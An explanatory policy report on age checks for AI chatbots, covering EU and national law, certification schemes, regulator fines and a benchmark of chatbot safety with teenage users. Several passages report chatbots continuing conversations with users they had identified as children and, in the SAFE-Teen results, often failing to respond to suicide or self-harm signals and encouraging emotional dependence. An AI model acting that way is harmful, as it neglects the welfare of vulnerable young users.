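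A face scan that only returns "probably 21 to 25" therefore usually falls outside the prohibition. The selfie is still personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis for using it and should delete it quickly. But if the provider turns the face into a template that can identify the same person on a second attempt, the prohibition applies.

Document checks often fall under the stricter rule because the software compares a selfie with the passport photograph to confirm that they show the same person. A provider that relies on consent for this comparison must give people a real choice, because consent is not freely given if they need to give it to use the service. In this respect, estimation fits data protection law better than document checks do.

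The AI Act may reduce that advantage. Its definition of biometric data does not require that the data identify anyone, and its recitals list age among the categories into which software can sort people by their biometric data. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that sorts people in this way by sensitive or protected characteristics. It is arguable whether a face scan for age belongs on that list. If it does, the scan's maker will have to meet the Act's requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight.

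### Tokens from the EU age verification app

The Commission's preferred method lets users prove their age without sending the service an image of their face or an identity document. A user activates the EU age verification app and proves their age once, for example with a national electronic identity. A trusted issuer then gives the app a proof that the user is 18 or over. When a website asks for proof of age, the app presents this proof and the website checks that it is valid. The Commission calls this "double-blind" because the website doesn't receive the user's name or birth date, and the issuer doesn't learn which websites the user visits.

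A reusable proof of age, which the EDPB calls a token, is more accurate than a face scan and reveals less personal information than an identity document. The guidelines require a platform to use the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. Where the app is available, asking adults to upload a passport is therefore hard to justify, and the main argument for estimation, that it spares people from uploading one, no longer applies.

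The problem with the European Commission's age verification app is availability. *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) declared the app ready for deployment on April 29 and set a target of making it available to citizens by the end of 2026. Member states may offer it on its own or as part of the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for identity documents that each of them must provide by the same date. The target for the age app is only a recommendation, according to Inside Privacy (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, criticised the plan because the Commission cannot enforce it and 20 of the 27 member states had given no timeline. It added that several countries were already behind with their wallets.

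The app also requires a suitable phone and an identity that the issuer can check. The EDPB wants people who lack either one to have another way to prove their age where reasonably possible. The basic proof shows only that someone is at least 18. The app can prove lower ages only in countries that have valid proofs of age for younger people, so it may not help a service that has to tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds.

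These limits matter less for an assistant that gives every user the minors' version by default. Adults could unlock the rest with a token, or with a face scan that includes a buffer if they don't have the app, and nobody would have to prove that they were a child. If the service is a platform, its provider could not simply rely on an age signal from a phone's operating system in the EU, as it can in California, because the Commission leaves the platform responsible for whether the method works.

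### Germany and Italy

National laws add their own requirements. Inside Privacy notes that these must be compatible with EU law, in particular the DSA.

Germany allows hardcore pornography only in closed user groups. The systems it has approved for these groups identify adults and then authenticate them again at every visit. The second step addresses a weakness of most age checks, which is that a teenager can borrow his father's account. Unlike the UK's duty on publishers, the German rule probably also covers a chatbot that writes explicit roleplay, because German law treats written pornography as pornography.

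Germany emphasizes identification but leaves some room for estimation. Since 2022, the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), which assesses age-check systems, has also given positive ratings to some that use facial age estimation with a buffer.

Italy's Law No. 132 of 2025, in force since October 2025, regulates access to AI itself. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI technologies and to have their data processed as a result. Minors aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves if the provider's explanations are easy to find and understand. The law is much broader than Germany's, since it covers homework help as well as erotic roleplay, but it requires consent where Germany requires exclusion.

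The law does not prescribe a method for checking age, but estimation works poorly for an age limit of 14. In the earlier bell-curve example, 40% of 13-year-olds would pass a threshold of 14. Raising the threshold to 21 would cut that to 2%, but it would also send 84% of 17-year-olds to another check. Many of them would then have to involve a parent, although the law does not require it. Estimation could still clear most adults. For teenagers, a provider will probably have to accept a stated age and watch for evidence that contradicts it. That is a risk in Italy, where the data protection authority fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, partly for having no age checks.

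The think tank interface argues that minors in Europe remain poorly protected mainly because governments and regulators have not implemented and enforced existing rules, including Germany's.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The European Parliament (2025) called for a minimum age of 16 for services that include AI companions. In July 2026, an expert panel appointed by the Commission recommended that children under 13 not use social media or AI companions unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

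The Commission followed with the KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), the bill would bar children under 13 from social media and require users to be at least 15 to open their own accounts. Children aged 13 and 14 could use limited accounts through a parent. Online services and app stores would have to introduce age assurance, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

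AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors. Providers could not let these systems simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency, and Roeingh notes that this duty extends to "general conversational chatbots". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. These rules would cover the private assistants that Article 28 misses. "Off by default" is easy to apply to a chatbot inside a social network but harder to apply to an app that is only a chatbot.

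The bill is not yet law. It needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states, and both can still change it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

The bill's chatbot rules depend on whether a user is under 18, and any adult who has the EU app can use it to prove their age. A provider could therefore leave companion features off until a user presents a token, and use estimation only for adults without one. The social media rules depend on ages 13 and 15, when few children have identity documents and the app may offer no proof. Platforms would have to rely on parents or on estimates, and the Commission has called a two-year error too large for an age limit of 13.

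Roeingh doubts that an age limit solves the harder problem of deciding where ordinary engagement with a chatbot ends and dependency begins. A provider can test in an afternoon how many 17-year-olds its face scan lets through, but dependency may take months to appear.

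## What does certification of an age check prove?

A certificate proves that an independent body tested one version of an age check under stated conditions and found that it reached a stated accuracy. It does not prove that a service using the check obeys the law or catches most of its minors. This matters for chatbots because New York accepts only certified methods, and the draft rules in California and Colorado accept any method that satisfies the international standard. Companies have announced certificates for face scans, email checks and document checks, but a model that predicts age from an account is much harder to test.

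### Does either standard set a pass mark?

ISO/IEC 27566-1 leaves it to regulators to decide how accurate an age check has to be. It requires a provider to measure the check's accuracy, review the figure regularly and state it in a "practice statement" that describes how the check works. On accuracy alone, a check that is right 80% of the time could comply as long as the provider stated that figure. A company that meets the standard has therefore shown that it has measured its error rate, but not that the rate is low. California's draft would still require the method to be reasonably effective, and Colorado's would compare its errors with those of the rest of the industry.

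The engineers' association IEEE sets numbers for different levels of assurance in its *Standard for Online Age Verification* (IEEE 2089.1, 2024) and suggests a use for each level.

| Level | Suggested use | Highest false positive rate | Accuracy of estimates | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Buying an offensive weapon | 1% | 95% within 1 year | Weekly |
| Enhanced | Online gambling | 1% | 95% within 1 year | Monthly |
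| Standard | Pornography | 3% | 95% within 2 years | Yearly |
| Basic | Milder content for older children | 5% | 95% within 3 years | Never |

*At a fifth level, "asserted", users only state their age.*

The weakest part of a check determines its overall level, so a chatbot that checks each user only once cannot rise above Basic, however accurate the check is. IEEE's false positive rates are not comparable with New York's because, at the strictest level, IEEE counts anyone whose age a check overstates by more than a year, while New York counts only minors who pass as adults.

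Face scans fall short of these numbers on a plain reading. The best algorithm in NIST's tests for ages 13 to 16 is off by about two years on average. If its errors follow a bell curve, about 77% of its estimates are within three years of the true age, and even Basic requires 95%. A face scan could still be one step in a longer process, because IEEE tells auditors to judge such a process as a whole. New York instead tests each method separately, an approach the Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised.

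One clause of the standard lists four confidence levels, an annex lists five, and IEEE's explainer, *What Are the Indicators of Confidence for Online Age Verification?*, lists a different four. A company that advertises "standard" confidence should say which list it is using.

### Who accredits the certifier?

The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British not-for-profit company, writes the rules for certificates and keeps a public register of holders. A separate company, AVID Certification Services, carries out the audits and makes its own decisions, according to the ACCS page *About the Scheme*. The ICO's register of certification schemes shows that AVID is accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. The accreditation schedule that UKAS (2025) issued in February 2025 lists the scheme's older rules on age estimation, because ISO/IEC did not publish their standard until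 that December.

On July 21, 2026, a week before New York released its final rules, the scheme published *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a notice for companies that would need certificates there. In it, the scheme calls itself the "only accredited Conformity Assessment Body" offering certification against the two standards. This is imprecise, because AVID does the certifying and the scheme's rules allow any accredited body to do the same. But at least in July, a company that needed a certificate for New York may have had only one place to get it.

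### From application to certificate

A company applies with a practice statement that sets out its methods, data sources, claimed accuracy and any users it excludes. The scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) describes the rest of the process. Auditors spend at least two days on the documents and at least four on the system, comparing the reported results with the raw data, watching the check in operation and interviewing staff. Someone who took no part in the audit reviews the file, and a certification officer makes the decision. A certificate lasts up to three years, with an audit every year. The IEEE version usually takes 8 to 12 weeks, according to the scheme's page on IEEE 2089.1 certification.

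The scheme also supplies the pass marks that the ISO/IEC standard lacks.

| Level | Lowest accuracy | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80% | 30 |
| Effective | 90% | 300 from one demographic group |
| Highly Effective | 95% | 300 in each of at least three skin tones and both genders |
| Strict | 99% | 3,000 from several groups and settings |

*Some statistical designs need fewer people. For Highly Effective, 400 in total can be enough.*

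Accuracy here means the share of all results that are correct, so it depends on who takes the test. Suppose a tester checks 900 adults and 100 minors, and the software rejects 10 of the adults and passes 40 of the minors. It is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, or 95%, but its false acceptance rate, the share of minors it passes, is 40%. The scheme requires auditors to report error rates as well, but its model certificate has no separate line for them. Anyone who relies on a certificate should ask for the false acceptance rate.

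The name of the third level, "highly effective", can also mislead because the UK's legal standard uses the same words. When the British supplier Verifymy obtained its ISO/IEC certificate, its chief operating officer welcomed the recognition of its email checks and face scans as "highly effective", a rating that came from the certifier rather than from Ofcom.

A schedule attached to each certificate gives the software version, the countries and uses it covers, and its limits. For example, Yoti received a certificate for its face scan in 2020 on condition that it set a limit at an uncertainty of 4.6 years, according to *Yoti's AI-powered age estimation software earns independent certification* in Biometric Update. Presumably the software was to give no estimate when its uncertainty was higher. The scheme's rules also state that a certificate does not cover the operations of the services that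 use the check, or an organisation's overall legal compliance.

### The extension for New York

Under the July notice, companies that already hold a certificate for either standard can apply for an "extension to scope", in which auditors assess only New York's additional requirements, mainly its error limits and its tests against cheating. Existing holders were asked to apply within 90 days of the rules' publication and new applicants within 30, with no guarantee that later applicants would finish in time.

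These dates suited social media companies better than chatbot companies. New York published its rules at the end of July, so the 90 days ran out in late October, about when Governor Hochul signed the chatbot law. A chatbot provider that waited for her signature missed both windows. Certification usually takes 8 to 12 weeks, so the provider would get its certificate between late December and late January. The SAFE rules take effect on January 25. New York's extra tests could take longer.

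### Certifying a provider's own prediction model

The July notice also covers platforms that run their own age checks, so OpenAI could apply for its age prediction model. Under the IEEE standard, a company that checks ages itself must identify all the management, systems and data involved, and anything it cannot clearly separate from the check falls within the audit. IEEE also bars such a company from using data it processes for age assurance for any other purpose. This rule would be hard to apply to a model that reads chat topics, because the chatbot needs the same conversations to answer users. ISO/IEC are more lenient and let a company keep using data for its original purpose.

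The harder problem is finding users whose true ages the tester knows. Testing a face scan requires only a photograph and a birth certificate, but testing an account model requires a real account with weeks or months of history and proof of who was using it.

OpenAI's records are a poor source of proof of users' ages. Users who have shown a document are mostly adults who wanted to leave the minors' version, and a selfie gives only another estimate. Teenagers whose parents have linked accounts would be easy to recruit, but they are the least likely to be hiding their age. It is most important to test the model on minors who signed up as adults. Testers would have to persuade them to admit that they lied, show proof of age and hand over their chats, in most cases with a parent's permission. Testers could imitate children instead, as Common Sense Media's did, but an adult's imitation is weak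 evidence for a certificate.

To be 95% sure that a model passes fewer than 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, New York's limit for that age group, a tester must test it on about 150 of them with no mistakes. If the model makes a few mistakes, the tester needs many more children. The top two levels of the British scheme also call for tests across skin tones or other demographic groups, and a chatbot company usually doesn't know its users' skin tone.

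The scheme accepts test data from the company. Its rules require the tester to keep the final test data separate from the design data. This stops the company from tuning the model to the test, but the company could still supply accounts that are unusually easy to classify.

A certificate for such a model should also state how much account history the model had during testing. A model that finds 95% of minors after three months may find very few in the first week, when Common Sense Media's accounts went unnoticed.

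### When the model changes

Under the scheme, a company may make a minor change without an audit and record it for the next yearly visit. It must report a major change within 30 days, and the certifier then decides whether to audit again. A change is major if it alters the accuracy level, adds or removes a method, or materially affects privacy or security.

The company is the first to judge which kind of change it has made. After retraining a prediction model, it can find out whether accuracy has changed only by testing the model again on users of known age. The continuous monitoring that the scheme asks for "where technically feasible" has the same problem. Software can easily record how many users the model classes as minors each day, but not how many minors it misses.

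A prediction model can also become less accurate without being changed. If a new version of ChatGPT attracts more adults who want help with coursework, chats about coursework become a less reliable sign that a user is a teenager. The scheme's definition of a major change covers changes to the age check and its declared uses, but not changes in how people use the product.

### Which chatbot companies hold certificates?

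Google has held a certificate for its own facial age estimation, which appeared in the UK scheme's register in late 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Google receives certificate for facial age estimation in the UK*. The certificate predates the ISO/IEC standard and would not have covered age estimates based on Gemini conversations. OpenAI, Character.AI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced certificates for their models.

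Persona checks selfies and documents for OpenAI and Character.AI. *What is IEEE 2089?* (Chen, 2026), an article on Persona's website, says that the company's products "align with" IEEE 2089.1 but doesn't name a certificate. Alignment is the company's own assessment, though Persona may hold certificates that the article leaves out. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* named Yoti as OpenAI's supplier, whereas OpenAI's help page now names Persona. A chatbot company that relies on its supplier's certificate has to check the new supplier's certification whenever it switches.

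### Why live services do worse than tests

Certified accuracy is measured on people who agreed to be tested, most of whom had no reason to cheat. IEEE tells auditors to assume that an attacker has one minute and ten US dollars for each attempt. That covers a printed photograph or a borrowed phone, but not a teenager who spends an evening following a video about how to fool the software. Auditors may assume more time and money.

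A company can also buy a certified component and use it badly. Some services Ofcom studied had left out a buffer or a liveness check, though Ofcom did not say whether their products were certified. The British scheme tries to prevent such misuse by requiring suppliers to block settings that weaken the check, such as a lower threshold, but it does not control what a chatbot does with the result.

Testing an age check also doesn't show whether the provider acts on later evidence. ISO/IEC advise a provider that finds information contradicting a user's age to gather more evidence or warn the service. An obvious example for a chatbot is a user with an adult account who writes that they are 13. Because the advice is not a requirement, an auditor could pass a system that ignored it.

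### Who profits from certification?

The trade association NetChoice objects that the businesses praising New York's rules also sell the services those rules require. Its statement on the final rules names Yoti, the British scheme and the Age Verification Providers Association, all of which the Attorney General quoted in support. The overlap extends to the standards. According to IEEE, Iain Corby chairs the group responsible for the IEEE standard. He also represented the vendors' association at an FTC workshop, where he called for independent certification to both standards. Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* describes how much business the laws have brought the industry.

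The objection is a fair reason to examine the certifier's work, but NetChoice's members have an interest too, because they lose users when checks are strict. Leaving them to assess themselves would probably be worse. The chatbots that Figueira and colleagues tested kept chatting even after correctly guessing that the user was a child, and OpenAI's error rate became public only through a leak. A certifier at least must answer to an accreditation body, may not consult for its clients, and can lose its accreditation.

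With only one certifier, companies cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor, but there is also no second auditor whose results could show that the first was too lenient. Publishing the results would help outsiders detect this. New York does not require publication, but the British scheme's register lists each certificate's accuracy level and status. If the register also gave the false acceptance rate at each age, outsiders could compare every certified check with New York's limits.

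## Which age checks have regulators and courts rejected?

In the cases below, regulators have rejected only one age check that relied on probability, and did so because a child could fool it with an adult's photograph. Most of the other companies they fined had no age check, at least at first. Cases against TikTok, Pornhub and ChatGPT could test estimation and inference more thoroughly, but none appears to have reached a decision.

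| Check in place | Decided | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Itai Tech; a pornography provider fined in September 2026 | |
| None at first, then a stated age | Replika; Reddit | |
| Probabilistic | AVS Group | TikTok; Pornhub (partly); ChatGPT in Florida |
| Unclear | Fapello | Joi.com |

The table leaves out two official inquiries into companion chatbots and a settlement with Meta because none of them included a ruling on an age check.

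### Services with no check

Itai Tech ran Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that used AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the site did not appear to have taken steps to introduce highly effective age assurance. In November 2025, Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for this and £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Itai Tech paid and blocked visitors from the UK, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. The duty that Itai Tech broke allows "age verification or age estimation (or both)" if the method is highly effective, so a face scan that met this standard could have kept the site open to British adults.

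Ofcom fined another adult site, Fapello, £600,000 in July 2026 for failing to keep children away from pornography and £30,000 for not answering its questions, then closed the case in August. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance* (2025) doesn't describe what check the site used, if any. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. That site has since introduced checks.

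By mid-July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had either added age checks or blocked UK users, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026). Ofcom had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million, with individual fines from £50,000 to £1.35 million.

A missing age check is much easier to prove than a weak one, because an investigator only has to open the site. In June 2026, 26 of the UK's 100 most popular pornography sites still neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. While that remains true, a regulator that puts the greatest risks first will spend much of its time on companies that have no age checks.

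### Replika and Reddit

The only chatbot company fined in these cases is Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika. Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined it €5 million in 2025. Luka said it excluded minors, but it had no mechanism to check anyone's age. It later added an age gate that relied on users to state their own age, and the authority found this deficient too.

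The fine against Replika's maker also covered other data protection breaches, including the lack of a proper legal basis for using people's conversations, so it doesn't show how large a fine for a missing age check alone would be. It isn't evidence about age estimation either, because the company had not relied on it.

Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but for years it did nothing to check whether users were old enough. In February 2026, the UK's ICO fined it about £14.5 million, more than three times what Ofcom had fined its first seven adult content providers combined. The ICO reasoned that without a robust age check, Reddit had no lawful basis for using the personal data of children under 13. Reddit had also failed to assess the risks to children before January 2025. The company said it would appeal.

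Since July 2025, Reddit has verified ages for adult content and asked new users to state their age when they open an account. The ICO warned that self-declaration is easy to get around. In both cases the regulator criticised self-declaration, but it imposed the fine mainly for the period before the company asked users their age.

The ICO's reasoning applies to chatbots more easily than Ofcom's, because it doesn't depend on what the service shows. The ICO faulted Reddit for collecting data from children whom its own terms excluded. ChatGPT also excludes under-13s and asks new users only for a birth date, and a conversation with an assistant can contain far more personal information than a forum post. OpenAI does have age prediction, which Reddit lacked, and the ICO would have to decide whether that difference is enough.

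### AVS and the uploaded photograph

AVS Group runs 18 pornography sites. Ofcom began investigating it on July 30, 2025, five days after the duty to keep children away from pornography took effect for sites with user uploads. Some of the sites had no age check. Others had visitors upload a photo, which Ofcom (2025) described as "what [AVS] refers to as age verification".

The check had no liveness detection, so it did not establish that the person in the photo was the user. Ofcom pointed out that a child could upload a picture of an adult and concluded that the method was not capable of being highly effective (*Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance*, 2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law across Europe, drew attention to this part of the decision because the service had an age check that did not work.

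Ofcom doesn't say how the software judged the photos. But if an adult's picture was enough to get in, the software presumably estimated age from the face. If so, AVS is the only case in which a regulator has rejected a probabilistic check and imposed a penalty.

The decision offers little guidance on accuracy. Ofcom didn't need to know how many 17-year-olds the software mistook for adults, because a child could get past even a perfect estimator by using an adult's photo. The check failed on robustness, one of the four UK criteria, and Ofcom did not address what error rate is acceptable. Ofcom also set a single penalty for the missing checks and the bad one, so the penalty for a bad check alone is unknown.

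Ofcom fined AVS £1 million, plus £50,000 for ignoring a request for information. It also imposed daily penalties of £1,000 and £300 until AVS dealt with each failure. The £1,000 penalty stopped at a total of £8,000, after AVS introduced checks that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective on all 18 sites. The £300 penalty ran for its full 60 days and reached £18,000. By March 9, 2026, AVS had paid none of the fines that were due, and Ofcom was considering how to recover them.

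A chatbot company can avoid AVS's mistake fairly easily by requiring a live selfie, as Persona already does when it handles appeals for OpenAI. For an account-based model, the nearest equivalent to AVS's weakness is a false adult birth date, which kept Common Sense Media's test accounts in the adult version for a week. If Ofcom applied the same reasoning, it would care more about how easily an ordinary child could use that trick than about the model's average accuracy.

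### Pornhub relies on Apple

On September 23, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, Pornhub's owner, which relies on other companies' age checks for some British users. In May, Pornhub had begun to admit these users when other companies, including Apple, signaled that the user had already passed an age check (InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026)).

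Apple lets UK users show that they are over 18 through their account history, their payment details or a scan of a passport or driving licence, according to the magazine Attitude. Account history and payment details only allow Apple to infer a user's age, while a scanned document verifies it, so a signal from Apple that a user is an adult may be nearly certain to be right in one case and only likely to be right in another. Once users complete the process, Apple lifts some restrictions on the device, including a filter that blocks adult sites in its Safari browser.

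Ofcom suspects that Aylo did not test the new arrangement enough before launching it. It will also examine whether Aylo properly assessed the risk of children using the site, but not how Apple checks ages. Ofcom could therefore find against Aylo for poor testing without deciding whether an old account or a payment card is good enough evidence that a user is an adult.

Aylo remains responsible for the result, whoever carries out the check. The Age Verification Providers Association made the same argument, describing Apple's process as an internal way of managing its own accounts, not a service for other websites. The association's reading of the law matches Ofcom's, but it has a commercial interest because a free signal from Apple would replace the checks its members sell. Aylo has a commercial interest too. It reported that Pornhub's UK traffic fell by more than 75% after stricter checks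 began in 2025, and using a signal already stored on the phone takes visitors less effort than taking a selfie.

The case matters to any chatbot company that plans to use age signals in several countries. California protects a company that relies on an incorrect signal in good faith, but in the UK the same company would need its own evidence that the signal works.

### TikTok's inference model

TikTok provides the best available test of judging age from behaviour. New users enter a birth date, and those who enter one below the minimum age cannot immediately try another, according to Engadget's *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*. A model then checks data such as profile information and published videos for signs that a user is too young, and moderators review suspicious accounts. TikTok says a pilot in Europe removed thousands of underage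 accounts. This shows that the model finds some children, but not what share.

Ofcom opened its investigation into TikTok on July 16, 2026, a day after it reported that some inference models seemed to have missed many children. It also cited research that found children encountering harmful content on TikTok. In *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), Ofcom says it has reached no conclusion. It expected to spend at least three months gathering evidence and promised an update in October, but it doesn't appear to have announced a finding.

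In its defence, TikTok says it uses advanced inference technology "in line with major industry peers", according to Manx Radio's *TikTok being investigated by Ofcom over child safety measures*. That argument might help under Colorado's draft rules, which compare a company's error rates with those of its industry. It is weaker in the UK, because Ofcom doubts the method itself.

Ofcom's investigation of TikTok may not settle whether age inference can be highly effective. The duty to use highly effective age assurance depends on what a service's terms allow, so TikTok may be able to argue that the duty does not cover it. Ofcom is also investigating two broader duties to use proportionate systems, one to keep the most harmful content away from children and the other to protect vulnerable age groups from other harmful content. It could find that TikTok breached these duties because of what its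 feed recommends, whatever it concludes about the age model.

Even so, the TikTok case is the only one here in which a regulator has formal powers to demand data about a model that infers age and has said it intends to judge that model. A finding against TikTok would be the closest thing to a precedent for OpenAI, whose system works in much the same way.

### Joi.com and the questions to companion apps

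On January 15, 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, the provider of Joi.com, which offers AI characters as companions. Ofcom was concerned that the site allowed pornography without highly effective age checks, and suspected that Novi had not carried out a required assessment of whether children were likely to use the service. Joi.com had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) does not say what check Joi.com had, and the case was still open in June.

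Ofcom is investigating Novi under the rules for services where users share content with each other, which is an unusual legal basis for a chatbot. It fined Itai Tech, whose site also uses generative AI, under the rules for companies that publish pornography themselves. A decision on Novi's site, Joi.com, could show when a companion app counts as a user-to-user service, which determines whether a large part of the Online Safety Act applies to it.

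Elsewhere, regulators have asked companion chatbot companies about age checks without ruling on them. In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children from harms such as sexually explicit conversations and encouragement of self-harm. A company that refused to answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, but a company could comply with the notice by admitting that its age check was poor.

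The US Federal Trade Commission had taken a similar step a month earlier, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, to describe how they test their chatbots for harm to children and limit use by minors. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders contain no accusations of lawbreaking, but the answers could lead to an enforcement case.

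### Florida asks a court to restrict ChatGPT

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar minors from ChatGPT while the state's wider case continues, and to push OpenAI towards stronger age checks. This account comes from *Age Verification Florida* (2026), a blog article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. The court had not ruled by October 3. Florida has no law that requires chatbots to check ages, so an order would bind only OpenAI.

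A CaraComp article says the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and the paid version asks for an age but cannot confirm it. The article also describes OpenAI's age prediction and appeals. Both descriptions can be true if "verification" means checking every user at sign-up, which ChatGPT does not do.

The research that Florida cites, as CaraComp describes it, links heavier ChatGPT use by teenagers to loneliness and less socialising, and reliance on AI for writing to weaker brain activity and poorer learning. The research does not measure how often OpenAI mistakes a minor for an adult. A judge could accept the evidence of harm and grant the order without examining the age model.

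If a court ordered OpenAI to keep minors out, the model would matter because the court would have to decide what counts as doing so. OpenAI might offer its existing age prediction with a stricter threshold. Florida might answer that OpenAI must check age before the first message, which would require a selfie, a document or some other proof from every adult in the state who wants to use ChatGPT. OpenAI would then have to defend its error rate in public or in sealed filings, and the state would probably start with the leaked figure of 12%.

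### The settlement with Meta

A court can also impose age assurance through a settlement. In the summer of 2026, Meta settled a case brought by a group of US states. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the settlement a landmark and says it sets detailed requirements for how Meta must determine which users receive the court-ordered protections.

Meta's settlement is an agreement, so it contains no finding that the company's earlier checks were inadequate, and other companies can't treat it as a list of methods a court would reject. It does show that a company can acquire a duty to check ages without legislation. Florida's motion would have a similar effect on OpenAI, though OpenAI has not agreed to it.

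### Weak estimates that drew no fine

Few age estimates have been rejected, partly because of how regulators choose their cases. When Ofcom found social media and dating services using face scans without a buffer, it took the matter up with the companies directly, as a priority. The seven providers it had fined by mid-July 2026 all ran adult sites.

Talking to a company is quicker than bringing a formal case and may protect children sooner, but it leaves no published reasoning. Nobody outside Ofcom and the services can tell how bad a check had to be before Ofcom complained, or how much it had to improve. A chatbot company can't learn from the decided cases whether letting through 8% or 12% of minors is too many.

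The first informative decisions will probably come in 2027. Ofcom took four months to decide against AVS and nearly eight to decide against Fapello, both of which had failed to answer its questions. If it takes as long as it did with Fapello, it would decide on TikTok in early March and on Pornhub in mid-May. TikTok and Pornhub have more to say in their defence, so their cases may well take longer.

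## Can an age check protect minors in open-ended conversation?

An age check can keep most minors away from a feature that the provider can switch off, such as erotic roleplay. It protects them much less in ordinary conversation, because it only determines which rules the chatbot should follow, and chatbots often break those rules. The provider also has to plan for minors whom the check classifies as adults. It may find out about some of them only when they mention their age in a chat.

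### A gate needs something behind it

In *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics argue that legislators wrote age laws for services with existing content. A pornography site's videos can be labeled, and the sexual ones can be counted and put behind an age check. Texas's one-third threshold depends on such a count. A chatbot composes each reply after the user writes, and the same message can produce different replies, so there is no total from which to calculate a third, and nobody can screen a reply in advance.

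The argument has been somewhat weaker since September 2025 because newer rules don't depend on a service having a library of content. Australia's codes set requirements according to how likely children are to generate harmful material, and New York's law lists forbidden behaviours. But a chatbot has to follow a rule against encouraging self-harm in every reply. A pornography site shows no videos to a child who fails its age check, whereas a chatbot usually keeps talking to one who fails, under stricter instructions.

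The researchers describe several ways to adapt the law: separate products for each age group, filters that depend on the user's verified age, and a general duty on providers to test their models and publish the results. They expect a mixture of these and remain sceptical of age assurance in any form.

### Four places to put the check

In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, 100,000 of them minors, a check with a 10% false acceptance rate passes 10,000 minors as adults. The chatbot's design determines what those minors can then reach.

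| Design | Minors treated as adults | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Check at entry | 10,000 | The whole adult service |
| Check before certain features | 2,000 | Only those features |
| Minor protections for everyone, which adults can lift after a check | 2,000 | The whole adult service |
| Check at entry, then reassessment | 10,000, falling to 6,000 | The whole adult service until the provider notices |

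*The example assumes that a fifth of minors try to unlock restricted features and that reassessment finds four in ten of the minors who passed.*

If a service checks age only at entry, one mistake exposes the minor to everything, and nothing later corrects it. This design suits a service that is risky throughout, such as an app that sells explicit chat, but it is a poor fit for a general assistant. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, similarly argues that having phones block apps rated for older users doesn't work well when one app offers both restricted and unrestricted material.

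Checking age only before certain features limits the harm when a minor gets past the check. A 15-year-old who fools the check for erotic roleplay gains access only to that feature. However, the rest of the service is the same for everyone, so minors have no special protection in ordinary conversation. The design also fails for behaviour such as flattery, which isn't a separate feature that can be put behind a check.

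If everyone starts with protections for minors, a child who never tries to lift them is protected without anyone knowing the child's age. Minors who do try are probably older and more determined than average, so more than 10% of them may pass the age check. A provider could rule out false acceptance by making the protections permanent for everyone, but adults would then have no adult version.

Only reassessment can find a minor who has already passed the age check, and a provider can add it to any of the other designs. It protects minors only if the provider acts on the results. In the audit described earlier, five commercial chatbots kept talking to users they had correctly guessed were children.

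### How well do the protections hold?

Even when a provider correctly identifies a user as a minor, protecting them still depends on how the chatbot behaves. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on 106 situations written by clinicians, such as a teenager hinting at suicide or asking for a diagnosis. A language model played the teenager, adapting its messages to the replies, in chats of up to 20 exchanges. The team ran the situations both with no added instructions and with a prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid romantic roleplay and discourage emotional dependence. Another model graded the 32,555 chats against 22 safety criteria.

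The results show roughly what a chatbot gains from knowing that its user is a minor.

| Share of cases in which the chatbot failed | No added instructions | Told the user is a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43% | 25% |
| Discouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Keeping romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Refusing help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
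| Responding to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

Mistaking a minor for an adult therefore matters a great deal for romance and dependence, but it makes almost no difference for suicide and self-harm. There, the chatbots did just as badly when they knew the user's age, so an age check can't fix the problem.

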